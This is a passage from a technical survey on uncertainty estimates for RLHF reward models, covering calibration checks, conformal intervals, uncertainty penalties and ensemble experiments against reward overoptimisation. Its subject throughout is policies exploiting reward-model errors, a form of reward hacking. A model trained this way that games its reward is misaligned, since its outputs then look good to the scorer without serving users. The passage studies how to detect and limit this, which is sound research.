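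The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but trailed the head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a Skywork model raised both accuracy and the share of confident, correct predictions, especially for the two methods that keep the backbone frozen.

Increasing the backbone's size helped less and less. Accuracy improved or levelled off, but confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns to overconfidence in the larger models. The smallest models made most of their predictions close to 50% and were slightly overconfident in the rest.

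Most configurations in *RewardUQ* had an ECE below 0.10 and an EBCE below 0.04. The project page gives these limits for all configurations, but the paper's appendix reports that the head ensemble's EBCE rose sharply on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter backbone, where its ranking score was also poor. According to the appendix, the larger model may have overfitted. A head ensemble with good bounds on a small backbone may therefore not keep them on a large one.

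### What limits this comparison

The Skywork backbones have an advantage partly because they had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs, over 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains. The result shows that a backbone with extensive preference training makes a better starting point, but not how much of the gain comes from better uncertainty estimates and how much from better rewards. Since the ranking score uses α = 0.2, more accurate rewards would raise it even if the uncertainty estimates were no more informative.

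The interval widths also make the methods hard to compare. If the errors were Gaussian and the standard deviations correct, an interval of two standard deviations each way would contain the true reward 95% of the time, and one of half a standard deviation would contain it 38% of the time. Narrower intervals overlap less often, so more predictions count as confident. In addition, the linear head's standard deviations come from the unweighted curvature, which distorts them by different amounts for different responses. A fairer test would adjust the number of standard deviations in each method's intervals until the same share of pairs counted as confident under every method, then compare each method's error rate on its confident pairs.

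The good calibration that *RewardUQ* reports is partly a result of how it selected settings, although the final test used different data. For each method and backbone, it searched over learning rates and regularisation on UltraFeedback, discarded settings with a validation ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01, and kept the one with the highest ranking score. The validation set had only about 1,000 comparisons. If the mirrored data fall into ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance, and an EBCE of about 0.01 without any error bars, so the EBCE threshold is close to the noise level.

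Selecting a method's settings on familiar data can remove the part that matters most under optimisation. For the two smallest Qwen3 models, the search chose a head ensemble without anchoring, the penalty that keeps heads different where there is little or no training data. For the next three sizes, it switched off the centring term that the paper calls crucial. Neither choice necessarily lowers the score on UltraFeedback, because the training data cover the test pairs well.

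The comparison in *RewardUQ* doesn't include SNGP, Laplace-LoRA or an epistemic network with random prior functions. The evidence on SNGP in preference models still comes from the routing test by Xu and colleagues. *RewardUQ* also leaves out policy training, to separate the quality of the uncertainty from the many other factors that affect reinforcement learning.

### Intervals from held-back ratings

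Pan and colleagues start from numerical ratings of single responses rather than comparisons. Such ratings fix the reward level. They use HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, UltraFeedback's overall scores, and PKU-SafeRLHF's severity levels.

Their reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating a response would get and uses the median as the reward. Training uses the pinball loss. For the 90% quantile, this loss multiplies the error by 0.9 when the rating is above the output and by 0.1 when it is below, so the average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the output.

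The learned quantiles may be wrong, so a second step, conformal prediction, corrects the width of the intervals. It uses a fifth of the training data, which is held back from the model. For each held-back response, the system counts how many adjacent gaps between quantiles an interval has to span to include the actual rating. With 999 held-back responses and a target of 90%, it takes the 900th smallest count, and every new interval then spans that many gaps. On average, at least 90% of new ratings will fall inside their intervals if the new responses come from the same distribution as the held-back ones.

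The width of the quantile range mainly reflects how much ratings vary among responses that the model represents similarly, and much of that variation is aleatoric. As with a mean-variance head, nothing in the training makes the quantiles spread out for unfamiliar text.

### Errors in the least uncertain half

Pan and colleagues used an existing Llama 3 reward model as the backbone and compared their method with two groups of baselines. The first group estimates uncertainty from the model and includes dropout, ensembles and normalising flows. The second consists of conformal methods, including conformal quantile regression, which is the most similar to theirs. They ranked the test responses by each method's uncertainty estimates and measured its prediction error on the least uncertain half. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) and R², the share of the variation in ratings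 that the predictions explain. "Clear" is a conformal method that combines epistemic and aleatoric estimates.

| Method | HelpSteer error | HelpSteer R² | UltraFeedback error | UltraFeedback R² | PKU-SafeRLHF error | PKU-SafeRLHF R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.611 | 0.357 | 1.481 | 0.563 | 0.173 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.437 | 0.369 | 0.949 | 0.607 | 0.073 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.395 | 0.473 | 0.632 | 0.110 | 0.881 |
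| Normalising flow | 0.428 | 0.527 | 0.503 | 0.769 | 0.042 | 0.955 |
| Conformal quantile regression | 0.432 | 0.409 | 0.406 | 0.623 | 0.147 | 0.881 |
| Clear | 0.396 | 0.521 | 0.432 | 0.770 | 0.060 | 0.940 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.387 | 0.543 | 0.383 | 0.794 | 0.013 | 0.985 |

Their method was best on every measure, by a small margin on HelpSteer and a large one on PKU-SafeRLHF. The gains over a random half look bigger in the errors than in R². On UltraFeedback, the half the ensemble picked had an error 68% lower than the random half, yet R² rose only from 0.563 to 0.632. The ratings in the ensemble's half must therefore have had only 38% of the variance of those in the random half. The ensemble had mostly picked responses with similar ratings, so any reasonable prediction would be close.

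Every method also makes its own predictions, so a low error may come from a better predictor and not from better uncertainty. For example, basic split conformal prediction gives every response the same interval width, so it can't rank them, yet on HelpSteer it still had a lower error than the random half (0.544 compared with 0.611). Each method's error on the whole test set would have shown how much its ranking contributed.

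These metrics also don't measure calibration, because they depend only on the ranking, which wouldn't change if every interval were ten times as wide. The table doesn't report how often ratings fell inside the intervals. The evidence supports using the widths to sort familiar responses by reliability, but it doesn't show that the widths are the right size for a penalty.

### The same intervals in policy training

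Pan and colleagues also use the intervals to weaken the training signal from unreliable rewards. For a group of responses to one prompt, let V be the variance of the rewards and Nᵢ a noise variance computed from the width of response i's interval. They take S = V − (average N) as the variance of true quality, with a small positive minimum, and use

[S/(S + Nᵢ)] · (rᵢ − average reward)/√S

as the advantage. A response with a wide interval gets a factor near zero and has little effect on the policy.

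The printed formula for Nᵢ makes the noise variance four times too large because it divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 to get a standard deviation. For a Gaussian, that interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide. Suppose the rewards in a group have a variance of 1 and each has a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The correct values are N = 0.25, S = 0.75 and a factor of 0.75. The printed formula gives N = 1 and S = 0 before the minimum applies, which almost removes the training signal for the whole group.

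Subtracting N is also questionable. The reward is the median output of a fixed network, which doesn't change when annotators disagree. The variance of a group's rewards therefore doesn't include the rating noise that N mostly represents, so subtracting N can remove real differences in quality.

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract less reward hacking and better policies than standard training. However, their results section covers only the offline test, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work. They also warn that the intervals may become unreliable if the distribution shifts severely during policy optimisation, because the held-back data come from the training distribution.

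### Why held-out pairs can mislead

A held-out test may miss overconfidence on responses unlike the test data, as the earlier linear head shows. Its training comparisons differed only in the first feature. The Laplace posterior and the bootstrapped ensemble had almost the same uncertainty about that feature, but only the posterior had any uncertainty about the second, with a standard deviation of 1 per unit. Held-out pairs from the same source also differ only in the first feature, so the two methods would score about equally on any test that uses them. Suppose a policy then produces responses that are 3 units higher in the second feature, and each unit actually lowers the reward by 1. Both methods predict no change in reward, so both are off by 3. The posterior's standard deviation is also 3, but the ensemble's is zero.

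The ECE is also insensitive to rare errors. Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of responses by 5 points, gives them narrow error bars and is accurate about everything else. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the ECE can rise by no more than about 0.02. But if the policy generates 100 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, in which case an overrated response will probably be kept.

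A conformal guarantee has the same gap. It allows 10% of ratings to fall outside their intervals, and a policy may learn to produce the responses with those ratings. Pan and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, with enough data, coverage holds for almost every individual input. But the exceptions are rare only under the training distribution, and optimisation can make them common.

Evidence from image classification shows that an uncertainty method's performance on familiar data is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen methods, including SNGP, a last-layer Laplace approximation and ensembles. One measure was AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. On familiar images, most methods had an AUROC within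 0.014 of an ordinary network's, but they differed widely in how well they detected corrupted images. The best detector measures distances to clusters in feature space, and its uncertainty estimates could not separate right from wrong predictions on familiar images at all.

That detector had been tuned on corruptions of the same kind and strength, and its advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues made the corruptions slightly stronger. A test on shifted data can therefore also be misleading if the builder chose the settings using the same shift.

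### A checking procedure

The builder first needs a measure of true reward differences. In a simulation, the gold model can provide this if the builder samples each training label from its Bradley-Terry probabilities, which puts the reward model on the same scale as the gold model. If the labels always favour the higher gold score, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, they don't determine the scale of the rewards, because enlarging every correct difference always improves the fit.

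Human labels are less precise. If 20 annotators judge a pair with a true preference probability of 73%, the observed share has a standard error of 10 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.5 in the reward difference. This is precise enough to detect a response whose reward is 3 too high, but not to check a standard deviation of 0.22 on one pair.

For each pair, divide the error in the predicted reward difference by its estimated standard deviation s:

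e = (predicted difference − true difference)/s.

If the error bars are the right size, the average of e² is 1. An average of 4 means the bars are typically half as wide as they should be, and an average of 0.25 means they are typically twice as wide. Unlike the EBCE, this measure detects both bars that are too narrow and bars that are too wide. s has to be calculated from the variance of the difference between the two rewards, which includes their covariance. *RewardUQ*'s software runs on any prompts and responses but returns only a reward and two bounds for each response, so builders have to extract the covariances separately.

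The same measurement should then cover three sets of pairs, starting with held-out pairs because a method that fails on them can be rejected with little effort. The ECE and Brier score on these held-out pairs check the predictions themselves.

The next set has prompts from subjects, languages or formats that are missing from both the training and tuning data. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* shows why the error should be recorded with its sign.

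In this 2026 paper, a vision-language model learned to score partial solutions to math problems by their chance of success. When a weaker policy completed the solutions, the scores were too high on average, and more so on problems outside the training distribution. Error bars are symmetric and can't represent a consistent overestimate, so the average of e should be near 0, in addition to the average of e² being near 1.

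The last set, responses from the optimised policy, matters most. The builder can collect them at several stages of optimisation, for instance using best-of-n with n = 1, 16, 256 and 4,096, or successive reinforcement learning checkpoints. The builder then pairs each response with one from the starting policy to the same prompt. If the average of e² is close to 1 at the first stage and rises afterwards, the errors are growing faster than the error bars.

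Agnihotri and Kapoor checked calibration in this way for a language-model judge that estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then measured it on the answers of a policy in training. Its ECE there was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the same backbone with an ordinary readout. But on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average estimate was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. Their company built the judge, and a correctness judge is easier to check than a preference model. Still, the result shows that a reward model can have an acceptable average calibration error and be overconfident on hard cases.

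Distance from the training data can't replace measured errors when checking calibration. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained policies with three strengths of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Stronger penalties gave responses closer to the reward models' training data, yet the average disagreement in a three-member ensemble rose from 1.80 to 2.09. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three settings, and they describe the correlation between disagreement and the gap in rewards only in words, as moderate, higher and highest.

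Within each set, the builder should also check whether larger error bars go with larger errors. A simple test is to sort the pairs by s, divide them into ten equal groups and compare the typical error in each group with the typical s. With 100 pairs per group, the typical error has a sampling error of about 7%, so 1,000 pairs are enough to find serious faults.

A rank correlation between s and the size of the error summarises this in one number, but even a perfect posterior gets a modest value. Drawing a random error for each pair from a Gaussian with standard deviation s, then correlating s with the size of these simulated errors, gives the highest value to expect. The size of the predicted reward difference and the length of the response are useful baselines because they take almost no computation. Plausible confidence measures can be nearly useless on hard pairs. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*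 (2025), the highest token probability had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.64 for seven judge models on JudgeBench, where 0.5 is chance.

The right fix depends on how the average of e² varies across the three sets. If it is about 4 everywhere, doubling every standard deviation fixes the calibration. If it is 1 on held-out pairs and 9 on the optimised policy's responses, tripling the standard deviations corrects them on the policy's responses but makes them three times too large on the held-out pairs. No constant multiplier corrects both, so the builder needs different features or a different approximation.

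## Turning uncertainty into a reward penalty

Even well-calibrated error bars affect a policy only after the builder combines each response's mean reward and standard deviation into one score that best-of-n or reinforcement learning can maximise. Most published rules subtract more from uncertain responses than from certain ones, but they differ in how much they subtract. There is also a serious argument that a correct posterior needs no subtraction.

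### Four rules

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, define three rules for an ensemble: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Yang and colleagues use the variance rule with a Laplace posterior and add a fourth rule, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. (Their symbols for these two rules are swapped, so implementers should go by the formulas.)

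Suppose that eight of ten ensemble members score a response 3 and the other two, which have detected a fault in it, score it −1. The mean score is 2.2 and the standard deviation is 1.6.

| Rule | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | r̄ | 2.20 |
| Minimum | lowest rⱼ | −1.00 |
| Mean minus k standard deviations | r̄ − k·s | 0.60 with k = 1 |
| Mean minus k variances | r̄ − k·s² | 0.92 with k = 0.5 |

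Averaging gives little protection here, because the eight members that missed the fault outweigh the two that found it. Taking the minimum works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, and it has no coefficient to tune. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers the minimum partly for this simplicity, but Coste and colleagues warn that such a cautious rule can reduce performance.

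The size of the ensemble also acts as an implicit penalty coefficient in the minimum rule. If the members' scores are independent draws from a Gaussian, the lowest is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three members, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. Adding members therefore increases the average penalty even when the uncertainty about the response hasn't changed.

The other two rules respond differently to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles the standard deviations but quadruples the variances. To keep the same ranking, the builder has to halve k under the variance rule but can leave it unchanged under the standard deviation rule.

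Each prompt's reward level is arbitrary, and uncertainty about it affects the variance rule less than the standard-deviation rule. If the level has variance t and is independent of the rest of the reward, it adds t to the variance of every candidate. The variance rule then subtracts an extra kt from each, so the ranking doesn't change. Standard deviations don't add in this way, so a level with variance 3 raises standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0 to 1.74 and 2.00, which removes most of the difference between them. In a small ensemble, the levels also correlate by chance with the rest of the reward, so centring the rewards or subtracting the reward of a reference response is worthwhile under either rule.

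Some systems don't subtract anything. *RewardUQ* lists work that discards uncertain samples, and Xu and colleagues' router sends uncertain pairs to a stronger judge.

### An adversary that pays to distort the reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from a worst-case argument. Let p be the distribution of one response's reward. An adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but it pays β times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic score is

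r̃ = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To find the minimum, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define

Q*(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β)/C,

which is p tilted towards low rewards. Writing out KL(Q ‖ Q*) and rearranging gives, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) = β·KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β·log C.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q*, and the score is

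r̃ = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance rule with k = 1/(2β). The adversary lowers the mean by σ²/β, but the KL term offsets half of that, leaving a net penalty of σ²/(2β).

The mean and minimum rules are limits of the same formula. As β grows, distortion becomes too expensive for the adversary, and the score approaches the mean. For an ensemble, p puts probability 1/K on each member's score, and factoring out the lowest score R_min gives

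r̃ = R_min − β·log[(1/K)·Σᵢ exp(−(Rᵢ − R_min)/β)].

The quantity in square brackets lies between 1/K and 1, so the score exceeds the minimum by at most β·log K and approaches the minimum as β shrinks to zero.

For the ensemble with eight scores of 3 and two of −1, the table compares the exact formula with the Gaussian one.

| β | Exact score | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
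| 2 | 1.35 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |

At β = 2, the Gaussian formula subtracts too little because it ignores the skew in the members' scores. At β = 0.25, it gives a score far below that of any member, which no distribution over the members' scores could justify. Hahami and colleagues point out this second error.

The rule of subtracting k standard deviations from the mean reward doesn't follow from this argument. If the reward is Gaussian, the rule ranks responses by a fixed quantile, which is the 16th percentile when k = 1 and the 10th when k = 1.28.

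### Choosing between two responses

Suppose response A has a mean reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and response B has a mean of 2.6 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Both rewards are measured relative to the same reference response, which cancels the arbitrary offset shared by all rewards for that prompt.

| β | k = 1/(2β) | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 2.00 | 2.60 | B |
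| 2 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 2.35 | B |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.96 | 1.60 | A |

The winner changes at β = 0.8. Nothing in the posterior determines which side of 0.8 is right.

Noise in the variance estimate can also change the winner. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from K Gaussian samples as √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% with five members. At β = 0.5, B wins if its estimated variance is below 0.64. Five independent members would produce an estimate that low 37% of the time, even if both means were exact. Sampling noise does not justify using the exact exponential formula on a small ensemble, because the formula's result depends heavily on the lowest score when β is small. Hahami and colleagues recommend the Gaussian version as the default. A last-layer posterior avoids sampling error because its variance has a closed form.

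Coste and colleagues divide by K when they compute the variance, while Hahami and colleagues divide by K − 1. With five members, dividing by K gives a variance 20% smaller, so a coefficient tuned for one formula needs adjusting for the other.

Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy and present the resulting k as a principled default that needs no tuning. But they also write that the two coefficients have distinct roles, need not be equal, and are set equal for simplicity. The KL coefficient controls how far the policy may move from its starting point, while the adversary's β controls how wrong the reward model may be. The paper reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence that the default works.

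Published settings suggest that tying the variance coefficient to the KL coefficient would often be far too pessimistic. In one reinforcement learning run, Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a variance coefficient of 0.1. Tying the two would have raised the variance coefficient to 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50, giving A a score of 0 and B a score of −47.4.

### The case against any penalty

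*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem that a penalty seems to solve. Suppose three options are each worth zero and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. Best-of-n has the same problem because it picks the response with the highest estimated reward.

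Their remedy is to combine the estimates with a prior and rank the options by posterior mean, rather than to penalize uncertainty. A posterior mean is right on average given the estimates, and picking the highest one doesn't change that, because the choice depends only on the estimates. Unbiased estimates don't have this guarantee, because they are right on average for a given true value, which the person choosing doesn't know.

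So it matters what the numbers for A and B are. If 2.0 and 2.6 are unbiased estimates, and true rewards vary around zero with a variance of 1, the posterior means are

A: 2.0/(1 + 0.04) = 1.92 and B: 2.6/(1 + 1) = 1.30.

A wins without a penalty. If 2.0 and 2.6 are already correct posterior means, B is better by 0.6 on average and, if the errors are independent, has a 72% chance of being the better response. A penalty that selects A then lowers the expected reward by 0.6. A Bayesian linear head is closer to this second case, because its weight penalty has already shrunk the rewards towards the prior.

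Hahami and colleagues' own paper includes a Bayesian derivation that raises uncertain rewards. It treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal, averages over the uncertain reward and applies Bayes' rule with the starting policy as the prior. The resulting score is

β·log E_p[exp(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) for a Gaussian.

At β = 0.5, A gets 2.04 and B gets 3.60. They call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model when robustness is not a concern, but that holds only under their definition of optimality. The usual objective, expected reward minus a KL term, is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior replaces r with μ and adds no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.

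### When the posterior is wrong

The main reply is that nobody has the correct posterior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, notes that their guarantee fails if the prior differs from the true distribution. The example of A and B shows how a wrong prior can favour a penalty. Suppose 2.0 and 2.6 are again unbiased estimates, but the builder assumes a prior variance of 4 when the true value is 1.

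| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, correct prior | 1.92 | 1.30 |
| Posterior mean, prior too wide | 1.98 | 2.08 |
| Prior too wide, minus one posterior variance | 1.94 | 1.28 |

The wide prior makes B look better, and subtracting one posterior variance almost exactly corrects both scores. A prior that is too wide inflates a reward roughly in proportion to its posterior variance times its mean. For responses with similar high means, this inflation is close to a fixed multiple of the variance, which is what the penalty subtracts. For a response with a strongly negative estimate, the wide prior makes the reward too low and the penalty lowers it further. This does little harm in best-of-n, which wouldn't have picked the response anyway.

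Other faults are harder to repair. Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning prevents the disappointment that comes from selecting on noise, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), partly because the true reward function may not be among those the model considers. In the discussion below the post, he treats calibration as a separate requirement. If options with expected values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner would lower its estimates, even if Bayes' rule had not. But a learner can only make this correction for values it has seen often enough to check, and optimisation tends to produce rare ones.

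These arguments justify a penalty on uncertain rewards only if the reward model overrates uncertain responses more than certain ones. Builders can test this on the labelled comparisons from the calibration check by plotting the signed error in each predicted reward difference against the variance of that prediction. If the average overestimate is about 0.5 when the variance is 1 and about 1 when it is 2, k = 0.5 fits the data. If the worst errors occur where the variance is low, as with invented citations that the features don't capture, no value of k will remove them.

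### When bad responses matter more than good ones

A penalty can be justified even when the posterior is correct, if a bad response does more harm than a comparably good one does benefit. Suppose the builder assigns a reward r the utility −exp(−r/β), which flattens out for high rewards and drops steeply for low ones. An uncertain reward then has the same expected utility as a certain reward of −β·log E[exp(−r/β)], which is the same as the adversary's formula. β expresses how much risk the builder will accept, so the builder chooses it rather than estimating it from data.

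Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, apply this kind of caution to the policy instead of the reward. Let d be the vector of changes in the responses' probabilities and Σ the matrix of error variances. Their policy maximises the estimated reward subject to

dᵀΣd ≤ ε,

so it can move freely between responses with reliable rewards but must stay close to its starting point on the others. They prove that it is no more likely to do worse than the starting policy than one with a limit on the plain length of d. They also accept that it may earn less when the reward estimates are accurate. In an example with three responses, the ordinary policy had a 39% chance of doing worse than the starting policy, and the variance-aware one had a 0.15% chance.

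That contrast overstates what risk aversion contributes. The example uses unbiased reward estimates rather than posterior means, and using posterior means would also have lowered the uncertain response's score. A comparison with a policy trained on shrunken rewards would have separated the effect of risk aversion from that of shrinkage.

Banerjee and colleagues also assume independent errors, which weakens the case for caution about individual responses. Averaged over 1,000 prompts, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 leave an error of only about 0.03 in the mean reward. An error shared by all the prompts, such as overrating long responses, doesn't average out. A policy learns to exploit shared errors, but a penalty on each response doesn't distinguish them from independent ones.

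Applying the adversary's formula to the policy's average gain over the starting policy distinguishes them. The penalty becomes the variance of that average gain, divided by 2β. This variance includes the covariances between prompts, and each prompt's arbitrary reward level cancels. With a linear head, the variance is δᵀH⁻¹δ, where δ is the average feature vector of the new policy's responses minus that of the starting policy's. The builder can compute it from these two averages and the stored curvature H.

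### Choosing k without looking at the gold reward

Coste and colleagues chose k = 0.5 for best-of-n because it performed best, and Yang and colleagues compared values of k by their gold reward. A gold model is available only in simulations, and tuning k on its scores makes the method look better than it would be in use. This is less of a concern for Coste and colleagues' result, because they found that most reasonable values worked well. But their values don't transfer to a reward model with a different scale.

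If the calibration check shows that the standard deviations on the policy's responses are a third of the right size, the builder can start by multiplying k by 3 under the standard deviation rule or by 9 under the variance rule. The builder still has to decide how cautious to be, which is easier to discuss using the standard deviation rule's percentiles than a bare coefficient.

The builder can check k on the starting policy without labels by generating 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and counting how often the penalty changes which response scores highest. If it almost never does, k is too small to matter. If the highest-scoring response is nearly always the one with the smallest error bar, k is so large that the mean reward barely affects the choice.

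During reinforcement learning, a steep rise in the reward model's uncertainty about the policy's responses suggests that the penalty is too weak. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with clean labels, the variance between ensemble members nearly tripled when the policy maximised their average score. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the variance rose about 2.5 times under the average but only 20% under a variance penalty with k = 0.1.

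A flat curve is less informative, because the penalty pushes the policy towards responses with low variance whether or not they are good. Training a few extra ensemble members and leaving them out of the policy's reward gives a more independent check. If the penalised score rises while these members' average score falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the members it trains against. This check misses errors common to all the members, so people also need to compare some of the new policy's answers with the starting policy's. With 400 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not to choose between similar values of k. In a simulation, gold labels on prompts outside the final evaluation can replace the human comparisons.

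The effective strength of a penalty can also change during training. Sun and colleagues compute their overlap measure against the most recently stored reward distributions. As a result, the same response can receive a different penalty later, and a policy whose answers become more alike may raise its measured uncertainty. Plotting the average penalty alongside the average reward shows whether k still has the intended effect.

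If the penalty is too large, the policy hardly improves. Its KL divergence from the starting policy stays small, its mean reward barely rises, and drawing more samples in best-of-n makes little difference. The policy may also drift towards short, stock answers or refusals if these are common in the training data and their scores have small error bars. With an ensemble, a penalised score below every member's score shows that the Gaussian formula is no longer accurate, and the builder should reduce k or switch to the exact formula.

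## Testing whether the uncertainty limits overoptimisation

The direct test of an uncertainty penalty is to optimise a policy against the penalised reward and track the gold reward, or human judgement, during optimisation. Four studies from 2023 and 2024 ran similar tests, two with ensembles, one with Laplace-LoRA and one with a last-layer posterior. All four found an improvement over a single reward model, but in the ensemble studies much of the improvement came from averaging several models, which requires no estimate of uncertainty.

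### Separating the average from the penalty

Coste and colleagues trained reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The full dataset had 46,000 prompts. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained Pythia model and were trained on the same data, but with different randomly initialised heads and data orders. In one version of the dataset, a quarter of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement between annotators. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

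The best-of-n experiment used up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating them took about 700 hours of A100 processor time, and selecting the best of 12,500 corresponds to a divergence of 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% on clean labels and 75% on noisy ones, compared with the average single model. On noisy labels, using the ensemble's average score still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum score or subtracting half the variance from the average removed the decline in gold score.

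These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the reward scale puts zero. They also compare gold scores at n = 12,500, where the single model is already past its peak on noisy data, so anyone who noticed the decline could get part of the 75% gain by stopping at a smaller n. Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation hard to observe in best-of-n without the wrong labels. The ensemble members disagreed much more on the noisy data, probably because each fitted the wrong labels differently, and averaging is well suited to removing such errors.

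Win rates are easier to interpret, so the table shows how often the ensemble's final response got a higher gold score than a single model's. All the comparisons use noisy labels. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps.

| Reward model | Optimiser | Average score | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
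| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the improvement over 50%, and for nearly all of it with the two larger reward models. The penalty matters more in PPO, where it adds 7 to 8 points. This is probably because best-of-n can only choose among responses the starting policy already produces, while PPO can make very unusual responses common, and the members disagree more about those.

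With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation on their own, but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty. A KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough, and the ensemble methods stayed stable when training continued for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop the gold score from declining, and its policy ended with a clearly lower score. This shows that the ensemble provided a benefit that a stronger KL penalty could not.

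It is less clear how well a builder without a gold model would do, because Coste and colleagues used the gold model to choose the KL coefficient with the best final performance for each method in the main PPO curves. They also estimated PPO's KL divergences by averaging half the squared log ratio of the two policies' probabilities. This estimate is close to the true divergence only while the policies are similar. If the log ratio were 4 for every response, the divergence would be 4 nats and the estimate would be 8.

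In their appendix, the single model with the highest validation loss of the five did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. Validation loss therefore did not predict which reward model would fail, and a test with only one single-model baseline could have shown overoptimisation or none, depending on the model used.

### Different pretraining or only different fine-tuning

The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from the same pretrained model, and Gleave and Irving had suspected that this makes ensembles too uniform. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in December 2023 by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving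 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a fine-tune ensemble combines five with the same pretraining seed.

The training labels for the summarisation and dialogue tasks came from people. A larger T5 model trained on the same preferences scored the policies, and so, separately, did the language model PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences.

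On held-out summaries, the 25 models of each size had nearly identical accuracy, with standard deviations below one percentage point, but their choices still differed. Pairs of 3-billion-parameter models picked the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases if they shared a pretraining seed and in 40% if they did not.

In the best-of-64 results, the 3-billion-parameter reward model used for selection gave the chosen summaries an average score of 2.88, up from 0.67 before selection. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the chosen summaries at 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds scored them at 2.35. If the models with different seeds are more accurate, the selecting model overrated the chosen summaries by at least 0.53, and the scores from models that shared its seed revealed less than half of that error.

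As expected, pretrain ensembles did better. The table gives win rates against the starting policy for the 3-billion-parameter reward models, with the larger T5 model as judge.

| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, average | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, average minus one standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
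| Fine-tune ensemble, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble, average | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, average minus one standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Here the penalty made results slightly worse in every case except the smallest reward models on summaries, where it raised the pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the penalty at one standard deviation, so a milder one might have done better.

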